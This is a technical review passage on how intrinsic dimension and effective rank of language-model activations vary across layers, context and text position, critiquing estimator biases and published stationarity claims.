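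Unequal axes, as in the long, thin cloud described earlier, have the opposite effect. Levina and Bickel simulated a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which every pair of coordinates has correlation ρ. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the cloud stretches from a round ball into a line. Its covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 4ρ and four of 1 − ρ, so its effective rank is 5/(1 + 4ρ²), which is 2.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.9. The maximum-likelihood estimate, however, did not drop until ρ was very close to 1. Near that limit the estimate depended on the sample size, because 100 points were too sparse to distinguish the cloud from a line, while 2,000 were dense enough to reveal its width.

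A d-dimensional manifold does not fit into a flat space with fewer than d dimensions, so manifold dimension never exceeds ordinary rank. Manifold dimension can be far above or far below effective rank, but the two are equal when activations fill a flat subspace around the origin with equal energy in every direction. But scaling the activations to length 1, as Lubana and colleagues do, places them on a sphere, which has one dimension fewer. After this scaling, a round cloud in 100 dimensions has manifold dimension 99 and effective rank 100.

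Manifold dimension and effective rank can be equal even when a cloud is curved and has unequal axes, because the two effects can cancel. The surface of a sphere has manifold dimension 2 and effective rank 3. Stretching it to twice its length along one axis puts the eigenvalues in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, which lowers the effective rank to exactly 2. A rise in effective rank along a text could also come from activations bending through more directions, with no increase in their degrees of freedom.

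### Errors on data of known dimension

The estimators work well on clean, low-dimensional data. For the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet curled up in three-dimensional space, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 2.1 and the TwoNN estimate is 2.01. Language-model activations may have a much higher dimension, which the estimators would underestimate.

Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator with k = 20. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. Other choices of k did not remove the bias. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger space made little difference, so the error comes from the dimension of the data rather than the number of coordinates.

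Nearest-neighbour estimates come out low in high dimensions because the samples have no close neighbours. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points, which is about a million times as many when d = 20. With 12,000 random points on a 50-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the nearest neighbour is still about one radius away. At that distance, the sphere's curvature makes the probability inside a ball grow roughly as the 35th power of the ball's radius instead of the 50th, so an estimate from neighbour distances will come out near 35. Data sampled from a solid ball also has an edge, beyond which there are no more points, but Levina and Bickel judged edge effects small compared with the shortage of nearby points. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) confirms that TwoNN and Gride estimates are systematically low on high-dimensional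 spheres, which have no edge.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, found errors in the other direction. Before measuring small neural networks, Adly tested the estimators on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space, drawing 500 points from each and adding noise of scale 0.05 in every direction. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. The participation ratio also failed, because it does not account for curvature. The average error exceeded the 50 percent limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the dimension measurements.

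A rough calculation explains the size of the TwoNN error. On a circle of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour among 500 is typically about 0.006 away. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates, it separates two points by about 0.4, which is some 60 times that distance. The nearest neighbours are then mostly points whose noise happens to be similar, so the distance ratios reflect a 32-dimensional cloud. The estimate is 18.7 rather than 32 partly because 500 points are too few to reveal all 32 dimensions. On the eight-dimensional sphere, neighbours are about 0.6 apart even without noise, so the same noise should distort the estimate less.

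Noise can raise the dimension of data only up to that of the surrounding space. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* tests estimators on a noisy 10-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space, where noise can add at most one dimension. Average TwoNN estimates ranged from 9.40 to 10.51, and maximum-likelihood estimates from 9.25 to 9.61. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, noise could add far more dimensions. Slight variation along many directions has the same effect on neighbour distances as noise, even though the model's activations contain no measurement error.

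The errors have opposite signs because all three estimators measure how fast the number of points grows with distance at the scale of the nearest neighbours. When noise dominates at that scale, the number grows too fast and the estimate is too high. The number grows too slowly, and the estimate is too low, when the neighbours are so far apart that the overall shape of the data matters. Adding more points reduces the underestimation but can worsen the effect of noise.

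A nearest-neighbour estimate is a safe lower bound on the true dimension only if small-scale variation is negligible, which can't be assumed in a language model. Researchers nevertheless often treat these estimates as lower bounds. Agreement between estimators is also weak evidence of accuracy. Janapati and Ji checked that their TwoNN results correlated with maximum-likelihood ones, but the two methods make the same assumption and err in the same direction on high-dimensional balls. Levina and Bickel considered correcting estimates with simulated data of known dimension, but concluded that this would not solve the problem because the bias depends on how the points are distributed as well as on their number.

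## What dimension estimates have found across layers and kinds of text

An estimator with a large error can still rank layers correctly if the error is similar across layers. Most researchers who apply nearest-neighbour estimators to language models rely on this, and look at how the estimate changes from layer to layer rather than at its absolute value. In most models the estimate rises to a peak in the early or middle layers and then falls. The effect of context is less uniform, and depends on which activations the researchers pool.

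### The rise and fall

Ansuini and colleagues reported this pattern in 2019 in convolutional networks for image classification. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found it in transformers for proteins and images too. They averaged each protein's or image's activations over all positions and applied TwoNN to the averages. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then fell to between 5 and 7. In the image models, it peaked at about 25 to 32 and fell only to about 22.

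Cheng, Doimo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024; ICLR 2025). Each model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile). They kept only the last token's activation from each sequence, because in a model that reads from left to right only the last position has access to the whole text. Their data therefore resemble a column of the B × T × D array, with many texts at about the same position. They divided the sequences from each collection into five groups of 10,000 and ran Gride on each group. For every model and collection, they chose the neighbourhood size at which the estimate levelled off, which most often meant comparing the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

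Cheng and colleagues' estimates were in the tens at most. In four of their five models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had another peak near the output, usually lower. Halving or doubling the neighbourhood size barely changed the curves, and sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tested. Lubana and colleagues measured effective rank at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which falls within the peak that Cheng and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

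As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of a collection before cutting it into sequences, which kept the frequency of each word but destroyed syntax and topic. The peak became much smaller. The last words of real and shuffled sequences follow the same frequencies, so the difference must come from the words before them. (Neighbourhood sizes sometimes differed between real and shuffled text, but such changes had little effect elsewhere.) A second control used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The untrained model had no peak, and one grew as training went on, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

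The shuffling control shows that coherent context spreads last-token activations over more dimensions. Gride compares only the last-token activations of different texts, so this result does not show that a text's earlier activations account for its last one.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Classifiers that detected swapped words or implausible substitutions were at or near their best accuracy within the peak, while accuracy at recovering sentence length fell there. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, the starting layer of the peak had a rank correlation of 0.65 with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. Higher peaks went with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be chance (p = 0.09).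 The 15 combinations come from five models, so they are not independent of one another.

Later work has found the same shape in other models. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last activations of 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words, in five splits of 10,000. The estimates peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and three models had another peak near the output.

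*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* covers six smaller models. It pools activations differently, taking them from every position in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, for a total of about 1,800 activations per layer.

| Model | Length of an activation | TwoNN at its peak | Maximum likelihood at its peak | Maximum likelihood at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
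| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks stay between 19 and 22, although activations in the largest models have nearly three times as many components as those in the smallest. The maximum-likelihood peaks grow somewhat more with model size. Neither column isolates an effect of context, because the pool mixes different words, positions and passages. Both estimators also require independent samples, and activations from the same passage are not independent.

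A linear measure shows a similar pattern in the layers' feed-forward components, which process each position separately. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) counts the directions needed to capture a fixed share of the variance, as a fraction of the layer's width. In 76 percent of 58 models, this fraction is higher on average in the middle third of the layers than in the outer thirds. In a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B, the fraction averages about 91 percent and does not rise in the middle layers.

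### What context does to the estimate

Adding examples to a prompt should raise the estimate if a longer or richer context spreads activations out. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. They pooled the last activation of each prompt and compared the distances to its 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours. Such prompts conventionally end with the same word, "Answer:", so nearly all the variation between last activations must come from context. In Llama-3-8B, the estimate was 2.5 after the first attention component and peaked at 14 near layer 16. With five worked examples before each question, the peak rose to 16.5.

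Fine-tuning the model on similar questions raised the peak further, to 21, even with no examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model answered 64.8 percent of the questions correctly, and the original model with five examples answered 65.1 percent, so a higher peak did not mean higher accuracy. Llama-2-7B had no peak.

Context can also strongly affect how activations group by subject without much change in their estimated dimension. Doimo and colleagues clustered the activations and measured how well the clusters matched the subjects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In Llama-3-8B, the best match rose from under 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five, and it occurred at about layer 3 or 4. Yet the dimension curves in the early layers were similar with and without examples.

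Baroni and colleagues varied the structure of the context while keeping its words almost the same. They built 50,000 pairs of four-clause sentences that differ only in the linking word, such as "The blacksmith is babbling *and* the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling *that* the politicians are doubting". The version with "that" nests each clause inside the one before. They again pooled last activations in five splits of 10,000. The dimension estimates for the two versions were close through the early layers. They separated at or just before the peak for ordinary text in five of the six models, and earlier in Qwen. After that, the nested sentences had the higher estimate. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two.

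Other contrasts gave less clear results. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" interrupts its main clause, which makes it harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". Interrupted sentences had higher estimates in the early layers, but the curves merged after the peak, and in four models they crossed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because they measure at the end of the sentence, and only the uninterrupted sentence ends inside a nested clause. Ambiguous sentences had slightly higher estimates than unambiguous ones throughout the layers, but these estimates came from splits of only 2,176 sentences.

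They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak was especially disruptive for the nested sentences. This is evidence that those layers matter for nesting, but it does not establish that their high dimension is the reason.

### The words at the end of the texts

Comparisons like these are reliable only if the texts in both groups end in equally varied words. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia extracts, each ending in a noun. One set used a single noun 10,000 times, another used 10,000 nouns once each, and the rest fell in between. They pooled the last activations and ran Gride at six scales in eight models.

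Activations of the same word tend to cluster even when their contexts differ. If a set has m extracts per noun and Gride uses neighbours only up to the k-th, then when k < m all the neighbours can belong to one noun, and the estimate describes how context moves the activation of a single word. Once k exceeds m, some neighbours must belong to other nouns, and the estimate begins to describe differences between words. With 10,000 extracts and k = 128, this change begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 nouns. Adding nouns lowered the estimate up to that number and raised it beyond. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales of their main model lined up, without anything being fitted to the data.

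The number of extracts per word can reverse a comparison between kinds of words. In ordinary text, nouns had higher estimates than prepositions at almost every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, or roughly 4 extracts per noun and 230 per preposition. At k = 128, the noun estimates therefore mostly reflect differences between nouns, while the preposition estimates mostly reflect variation within single prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 extracts per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

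The nested sentences of Baroni and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Both versions end in the same verbs, from a list of 65, so each split has about 150 sentences per verb. TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, which will mostly end in the same verb as the point itself, at least up to the middle layers. The higher estimate for nested sentences therefore probably reflects how context changes the activations for a given verb. Estimates for ordinary text are harder to interpret. Among 10,000 sequences, a very common word might end several hundred and a rare word only one or two, so a single estimate mixes variation between occurrences of the same word with variation between different words.

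### One text or many

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, pooled along a row of the array instead of a column. For each of 2,244 prompts from the Pile, they estimated the dimension of its 1,024 activations at one layer, using the distances from each activation to its second and fourth nearest neighbours, and then averaged the estimates over prompts. The average again peaked in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens of a prompt raised the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered it for last activations.

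The two results are compatible. The tokens in a coherent prompt share a subject, which keeps the cloud of their activations compact, and shuffling disrupts this. Coherent context has the opposite effect between prompts, because each prompt's last activation reflects its specific text, whereas jumbles of common words are much alike. Viswanathan and colleagues likewise link the lower dimension of unshuffled prompts to shared meaning. They also found that prompts with higher dimension estimates had higher average surprisal, meaning that their tokens were less predictable to the model.

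Of these designs, pooling the activations of one prompt is the most similar to measuring context-explained variance, since both concern what the activations of a single text share. But the estimate ignores the order of the activations, so it cannot show how much the earlier ones account for the later ones.

### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rising half of these curves cannot be a rise in manifold dimension. Their argument has four steps:

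1. Each layer is a Lipschitz map, which means that there is a number L such that the layer never moves two inputs more than L times as far apart as they were.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension of the data.
3. The true dimension therefore never rises from one layer to the next.
4. Estimates do rise in the early layers, so they do not track the true dimension.

They conclude that even the shape of the curve is unreliable, because estimates with a steady bias would still fall or stay level wherever the true dimension did. The argument also applies to data on several separate manifolds, since pointwise dimension is local.

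To prove step 2, suppose the data have dimension d before the layer, so a small ball of radius r around a point contains a probability of about c·r^d. The layer maps that ball into a ball of radius Lr around the output, so the output ball contains at least as much probability. If the output had a higher dimension d′, its ball would contain only about c′·(Lr)^d′, which is less than c·r^d for small enough r. This is a contradiction.

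Step 1 holds for matrix multiplication, the usual activation functions, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to its input. Self-attention is an exception because it weights other positions by products of activations, so no single L works for activations of unlimited size. Schulte and Rügamer therefore restrict the claim to bounded inputs. This restriction is mild because the models in question normalise activations before attention, which limits their size. The proof also needs L only in a small neighbourhood of each point.

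A more serious problem arises between steps 2 and 3 when the data are last-token activations. A layer computes the new last-token activation from the old activations at all positions. The old last-token activation alone therefore doesn't determine the new one, so there is no map between them to which step 2 could apply.

A two-token example shows the gap. Suppose the first activation is (u, 0), where u varies between 0 and 1 from text to text, and the last activation is always (0, 1), so the last position has dimension 0. If a layer adds the first activation to the last one, as attention can, the last activation becomes (u, 1), which has dimension 1 because it now includes u from the context. This layer is linear and therefore Lipschitz, and the theorem still holds for the two activations taken together, which had dimension 1 from the start.

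The theorem therefore applies directly to networks that transform a whole image at each layer, but it does not rule out a rise in dimension at the last position of a language model, or in the averages over positions that Valeriani and colleagues used. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a trustworthy estimator's dimension estimates should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. An estimator that gave the right answer in the two-token example would fail this test if it were applied to last-position activations.

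### Finitely many strings

The paper's other argument fills this gap. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts, so the pointwise dimension of a model's activations is zero at every layer. The true curve is therefore flat at zero, and any estimated curve above zero is wrong, whether it rises or falls across layers.

The argument is valid, but it would also apply to any other data with finitely many possible values, including digital images. Schulte and Rügamer answer that an image approximates a continuous scene and can be imagined changing smoothly into another image, while nothing lies between two tokens. That is a fair distinction about the source of the data, but it does not affect a measurement at the distances a sample can resolve. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, and no sample of 10,000 texts could reveal that the set consists of separate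 points. The argument does show that the limit of ever smaller balls is the wrong target for text.

Users of these estimators can reply that the estimators measure dimension at a stated scale, and that a Lipschitz map can raise this dimension. Suppose the activations vary by about 1 unit along one direction and by a thousandth of a unit along each of fifty others. Their manifold dimension is 51, but a sample with neighbours a tenth of a unit apart would look like a line. If a layer stretches the fifty narrow directions a thousandfold, the manifold dimension remains 51, while the dimension visible in the sample rises from 1 towards 51.

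Cheng and colleagues take this position when they look for a range of scales over which the estimate is stable. The controls support the view that the estimates reflect something real, since noise in the method would not make the peak depend on training and word order. Osman and colleagues' results also support it, because a simple count of neighbours predicted where their curves would turn. But their results also show that an estimate at a finite scale depends on the sample as well as the model, so it has no clear meaning without the neighbourhood size and the mix of final words.

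### What the estimates follow

To find out what causes the curves, Schulte and Rügamer measured several simpler properties of last activations from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The number of coordinates cannot explain them because it is 4,096 at every layer.

The distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which brings the ratio of their distances closer to 1 and raises the estimate. For example, if neighbours 32 and 64 are at distances 10 and 11, the estimate is about 7. If both distances grow by 10, the estimate rises to about 14. In later layers, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fell.

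The lengths of the activations grew much as these distances did. Schulte and Rügamer think that the growth in length drives the growth in distance, but it cannot explain the estimates by itself, so the direction in which activations spread must matter too. Doubling every activation doubles every distance but leaves their ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image networks they tested, lengths mostly fell across the layers while the estimates still rose at first.

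The average cosine similarity between prompts did not explain the pattern either, since it stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia in all layers before the last. Schulte and Rügamer note, citing Viswanathan and colleagues, that cosine similarity within a single prompt rises across Llama's layers. This is another sign that one text behaves differently from many texts.

The property that did match was the entropy of the eigenvalues. Schulte and Rügamer subtracted the mean activation, found the share p_i of the variance along each axis, and computed

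S = −Σ p_i log p_i.

The exponential of S is a soft count of directions, which some researchers call effective rank. In all three language models, S rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the Gride estimates did. The two measures also agreed in image networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that dimension estimates for trained networks mainly reflect how variance is distributed over straight directions.

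The agreement is between the shapes of curves, and nobody has yet changed the spectrum of a model's activations to see whether the estimate changes with it. Mathematically, the estimate doesn't have to follow the spectrum. The curve built from cosines and sines in the discussion of manifold dimension spreads its variance equally over 100 directions, but a dense sample of it would give an estimate of 1. So if estimates follow the spectrum in language models, this is because of the properties of their activations at the sample sizes used.

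### What carries over to effective rank

Neither argument against manifold dimension applies to effective rank, so a rise in effective rank across layers or along a text contradicts neither of them. Its definition doesn't use a limit of small balls, so it is well defined for separate points. For example, a population spread evenly over 100 perpendicular points has manifold dimension 0 and effective rank 100. Lipschitz maps can also raise effective rank. In the stretching example, it goes from about 1 to 51 if the spreads along different directions are uncorrelated and centred on zero.

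The entropy result makes it plausible that effective rank also peaks in the middle layers, but does not establish it. Entropy gives small eigenvalues more weight than effective rank does, so the two can move in opposite directions. For example, if the spectrum changes from ten equal shares to one share of 0.4 and 600 shares of 0.001, the exponential of the entropy rises from 10 to 91, while the effective rank falls from 10 to about 6.

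Subtracting the mean makes an even larger difference. Without this step, the effective rank can be at most 1/c², where c is the average cosine similarity. For Schulte and Rügamer's last activations, this limit is about 25 in Llama and Mistral but only 1.6 in Pythia. The uncentred effective rank in Pythia would therefore be almost flat across layers where the centred entropy rises and falls.

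## How effective rank changes with position in a text

The studies of layers pooled activations from a fixed set of positions and compared them across layers. Lubana and colleagues instead kept the layer fixed and compared positions in the text. They found that the effective rank is higher at token 400 than at token 40, as expected if texts differ more from one another at the later position.

### The measured growth

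Lubana and colleagues ran samples from the Pile through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and computed the U-statistic over many texts at each of a series of positions, from about 20 to 500. In both models it "increases steadily with sequence position". They plot the curves but do not list the values, so only the ranges of the axes limit how large the change can be:

| Model and texts | Approximate range of the axis | Largest increase that fits |
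|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the Pile | 300 to 500 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, the Pile and web text | 90 to 120 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, simple stories | 65 to 80 | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, computer code | 50 to 100 | 100% |

For Gemma on web text, an effective rank of 90 corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.105 between two unrelated texts, and a rank of 120 to about 0.091, so unrelated texts overlap slightly less as the rank grows.

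As with Gemma, there is an unexplained gap between the two sets of plots for Llama. The appendix axis for Llama's layers 8, 16 and 24 runs only from about 10 to 70. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

Some of the rise in effective rank could also be due to chance. The error can be large even if the curve is smooth, because the same texts supply the activations at every position. If a sample contains several similar texts, the estimates may be too low over a long stretch of positions. Repeating the measurement on separate samples would show how much of the rise could be chance.

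### What shuffling the positions tests

For comparison, Lubana and colleagues computed the same statistic on a surrogate, which is artificial data made by destroying one property of the real data. They shuffled the already computed activations within each text, using a different random order for each text. In their control, Cheng and colleagues instead shuffled the tokens before the model processed them, which changed the activations themselves.

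After the shuffle, each position holds one activation from each text, taken from anywhere in that text. All positions draw from the same pool, so the effective rank must be the same at each one apart from random error. Lubana and colleagues report that the surrogate's curve is nearly constant, which would be true of any array of vectors shuffled this way.

The height of the surrogate's curve is more informative than its flatness. Let C̄ be the average of the second-moment matrices C_t over all positions. This is the second-moment matrix of the pool, so the surrogate's effective rank is 1/tr(C̄²). The average of a set of squares exceeds the square of their average by the variance, and the same holds for these matrices:

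average of tr(C_t²) − tr(C̄²) = average of ||C_t − C̄||_F².

The right-hand side cannot be negative, and tr(C_t²) is the inverse of the effective rank at position t. The surrogate's effective rank is therefore at least the harmonic mean of the effective ranks at the individual positions (the inverse of the average of their inverses).

In the toy array, the effective ranks at the three positions are 1, 1.8 and 3, and their harmonic mean is about 1.6. The pool has 5/9 of its energy on the first axis, 3/9 on the second and 1/9 on the third, so the surrogate's effective rank is 81/35, or about 2.3.

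The surrogate equals the harmonic mean only if the second-moment matrix is the same at every position. It can therefore reveal a change that does not appear in the original curve. Suppose that activations spread evenly over 100 directions in the first half of every text, and over 100 directions perpendicular to those in the second half. The effective rank is 100 at every position, but the surrogate's is 200.

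Shuffling the activations at one position among the texts does not change the effective rank at that position, as the toy array showed. So neither the curve nor the surrogate tests whether neighbouring activations depend on each other.

Shuffling within a text leaves much of the dependence between activations in place. Lubana and colleagues describe their shuffle as "destroying temporal dependencies", but it destroys only those that involve order. Activations from a text about whales stay together and still resemble one another more than they resemble activations from a text about tax law. The gap between the original curve and the surrogate therefore shows only that the distribution of activations at a single position changes along the text.

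### Similarity between positions

The autocorrelation test of Lubana and colleagues compares positions within the same text. They choose evenly spaced positions and compute the cosine similarity between the activation at each one and the activation a fixed number of tokens (the lag) earlier. They describe lags from 5 to 20, but the axis of the main heat maps extends to 30. In a stationary sequence, the average similarity at a given lag would not depend on position. They report that the pattern differs noticeably between positions, but don't quantify the difference.

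Lubana and colleagues use a separate surrogate for this test. They take the table of similarities between all pairs of positions and replace each entry with the average for its lag. If the similarity at a lag of 10 were 0.6 early in the text, 0.5 in the middle and 0.4 near the end, the surrogate would have 0.5 in all three places. The result is again flat whatever the data, so it only illustrates what a stationary sequence would look like.

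A change in cosine similarity does not show which part of the activations has changed. For activations of length 1, the average similarity between two positions is the dot product of their mean vectors plus a term for how each text's deviations from those means vary together. If the similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the entire fall could come from the dot product dropping from 0.4 to 0.2. The sequence would still be non-stationary because its mean would have changed, but the deviations within a text would be related in the same way throughout.

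### The inference to non-stationarity

If the rise in effective rank is larger than random error, the activations are not stationary, whatever causes the rise. The autocorrelation test supports the same conclusion.

Lubana and colleagues also present high context-explained variance under the heading of non-stationarity. It is not evidence for that, because a stationary sequence can be strongly correlated. Consider a sequence of vectors with 2,304 coordinates, built by the rule

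x_t = 0.9 x_{t−1} + 0.436 e_t,

where e_t is a fresh random vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw the first vector, x_1, from the same distribution as e_t. Each coordinate of x_t then has a variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 at every position, and the effective rank is 2,304 throughout. The similarity at a lag of 10 is about 0.35 everywhere. Yet the previous vector alone explains about 81 percent of the variance of the next, because e_t is nearly perpendicular to it. The sequence is stationary, and its context-explained variance is as high as the figure for language models.

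High context-explained variance is evidence against independence. It would be evidence about stationarity only if the share explained by a fixed-length context window changed with position.

Non-stationarity in this sense also has little to do with the structure of a story. Lubana and colleagues introduce their test as a way to assess whether activations reflect the relations between phrases in a passage, and they cite research on how people divide experience into events. But a text can be full of abrupt changes and still come from a stationary process. Suppose each token has a 2 percent chance of starting a new, randomly chosen topic. Activations would shift sharply at every change of topic, but these changes would be equally likely at every position, so averages over many texts would not depend on position. The tests detect drift that many texts share, so detecting events requires looking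 at individual texts.

### Competing explanations for the growth

Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as activations becoming "denser", meaning that later activations hold more information and so take more concepts to explain. Effective rank is poor evidence for this, because putting more concepts into each activation can leave effective rank unchanged or lower it. A rise means that activations at the same position overlap less across texts. Concepts that accumulate from context could cause this by making the texts diverge, but so could several other things.

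Many documents begin alike, which can lower the effective rank at early positions. Code files often start with a licence notice, and web pages with a menu or a cookie message. Suppose the mean squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts is normally 0.01, which gives an effective rank of 100. If 5 percent of the texts share an identical opening, 0.25 percent of all pairs consist of two such texts, and the squared similarity of their activations is 1. The mean rises to about 0.0125, which lowers the effective rank to about 80. Once the shared opening ends and its influence fades, the effective rank returns to 100, a 25 percent rise caused by only 5 percent of the texts. Starting each text at a random point in its document would remove this effect.

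A shrinking mean can by itself make the curves rise if they are uncentred. Subtracting the mean at each position would settle whether it does, but subtracting a single mean for the whole text would not. In a text of 500 tokens, four fifths of the positions come after the hundredth, so the overall mean mostly reflects late activations. Subtracting it could leave a large shared component in the early activations, which would lower the effective rank there and also make the curves rise.

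Effective rank may rise with position partly because texts are less likely to have the same token at later positions. Osman and colleagues found that activations of the same word tend to cluster even when their contexts differ. For example, if the mean squared cosine similarity were 0.2 for two activations of the same token and 0.008 for activations of different tokens, the effective rank would rise from about 84 to 101 as the chance of a match fell from 2 percent to 1 percent. Titles, headings and line breaks might well make matches more common near the start. To test this explanation, researchers could hold the current word fixed, either by comparing only texts with the same token at that position or by adding the same word to the end of every text.

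**Signals from the start of the input.** A model's activations may encode position in the text, and its attention components often copy heavily from the first token. If these contributions are the same in every text, they are part of the mean at that position, and centring removes them. If their strength varies between texts, they add a dominant direction that centring does not remove, which keeps the effective rank low. Effective rank could then rise with position because this direction weakens as attention spreads over more tokens.

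*Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, suggests how long such early effects might last. In the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the reconstruction error of SAEs trained on the attention component increases with position but is almost flat after 100 tokens. For the feed-forward component, the error peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly. Reconstruction error does not measure dimension, but if the same early effects apply to effective rank, they would more easily explain a rise before token 100 than one that continues to token 500.

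One experiment could control for most of these explanations. Researchers would choose several thousand target tokens deep inside different documents and run the model on each with only the preceding 20, 100 or 500 tokens visible. They would then subtract the mean in each condition and compute the effective rank at the targets. The targets and their places in the documents stay the same, so any remaining rise must come from seeing more of the text or from being further from the start of the input. To separate these two, researchers could add a condition that puts the same 480 tokens of unrelated filler before the 20 tokens preceding each target. Each target would then have as many tokens before it as in the 500-token condition, but only 20 would come from its own document.

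### Studies that vary position or context

The growth does not depend on the U-statistic. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of activations in Llama-3.2-1B. Their tool converts each activation into a string of zeros and ones, then reconstructs the activation from that string. A digit generally adds more to the entropy the more evenly it varies between 0 and 1 across texts, and a digit that never changes adds nothing. On artificial data made from r directions, each switched on or off at random, the estimate was close to r.

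Cho and colleagues took 262,144 texts from the Pile and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. The entropy rose with position and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off later.

Part of this rise is inevitable, because the first activation can depend only on the first token. The rest is evidence that the shrinking mean is not the full explanation. The autoencoder adds the same constant vector to every reconstruction, and this vector can absorb a component that all texts share, so a change in that component need not affect the entropy. Similar openings or a changing mix of tokens could still contribute to the rise, since both can alter how varied the activations are at a given position.

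*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) offers a more controlled setting, with sentences generated from artificial grammars. Both linear and nonlinear estimates of dimension increase with sentence length and level off at about 11 words. Shuffling the words sharply lowers the nonlinear estimate but raises the linear one, at every length tested. Effective rank is also a linear measure, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a model has formed a coherent understanding of the text.

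Activations can also become less varied as context gets longer. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues gave the model film-review sentences to classify by sentiment and measured the last activation of each prompt. The last token was always the colon before the answer, so a changing mix of tokens could not explain the result. Adding worked examples made the prompts longer and the answers more accurate, but lowered the entropy of these activations. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to suppress information irrelevant to the task.

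Doimo and colleagues also used prompts with a fixed ending, but found that worked examples raised the nearest-neighbour estimate. Their questions covered many subjects, whereas every film review called for the same kind of judgement. The models and measures also differ, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. Still, the disagreement shows that the effect of context depends on whether the added text makes the final activations more different or more alike.

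*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the experiment with truncated contexts. For each context length, Shi and colleagues collected the last token's final-layer activation from at least 10,000 samples and estimated the entropy of these activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and RecurrentGemma-9B. Longer contexts gave higher entropy, and entropy had an almost perfect negative correlation with the model's prediction error (−0.989 in Llama and −0.996 in Qwen). Entropy also rose with context length when they truncated the same kind of sample to different lengths for a question-answering test.

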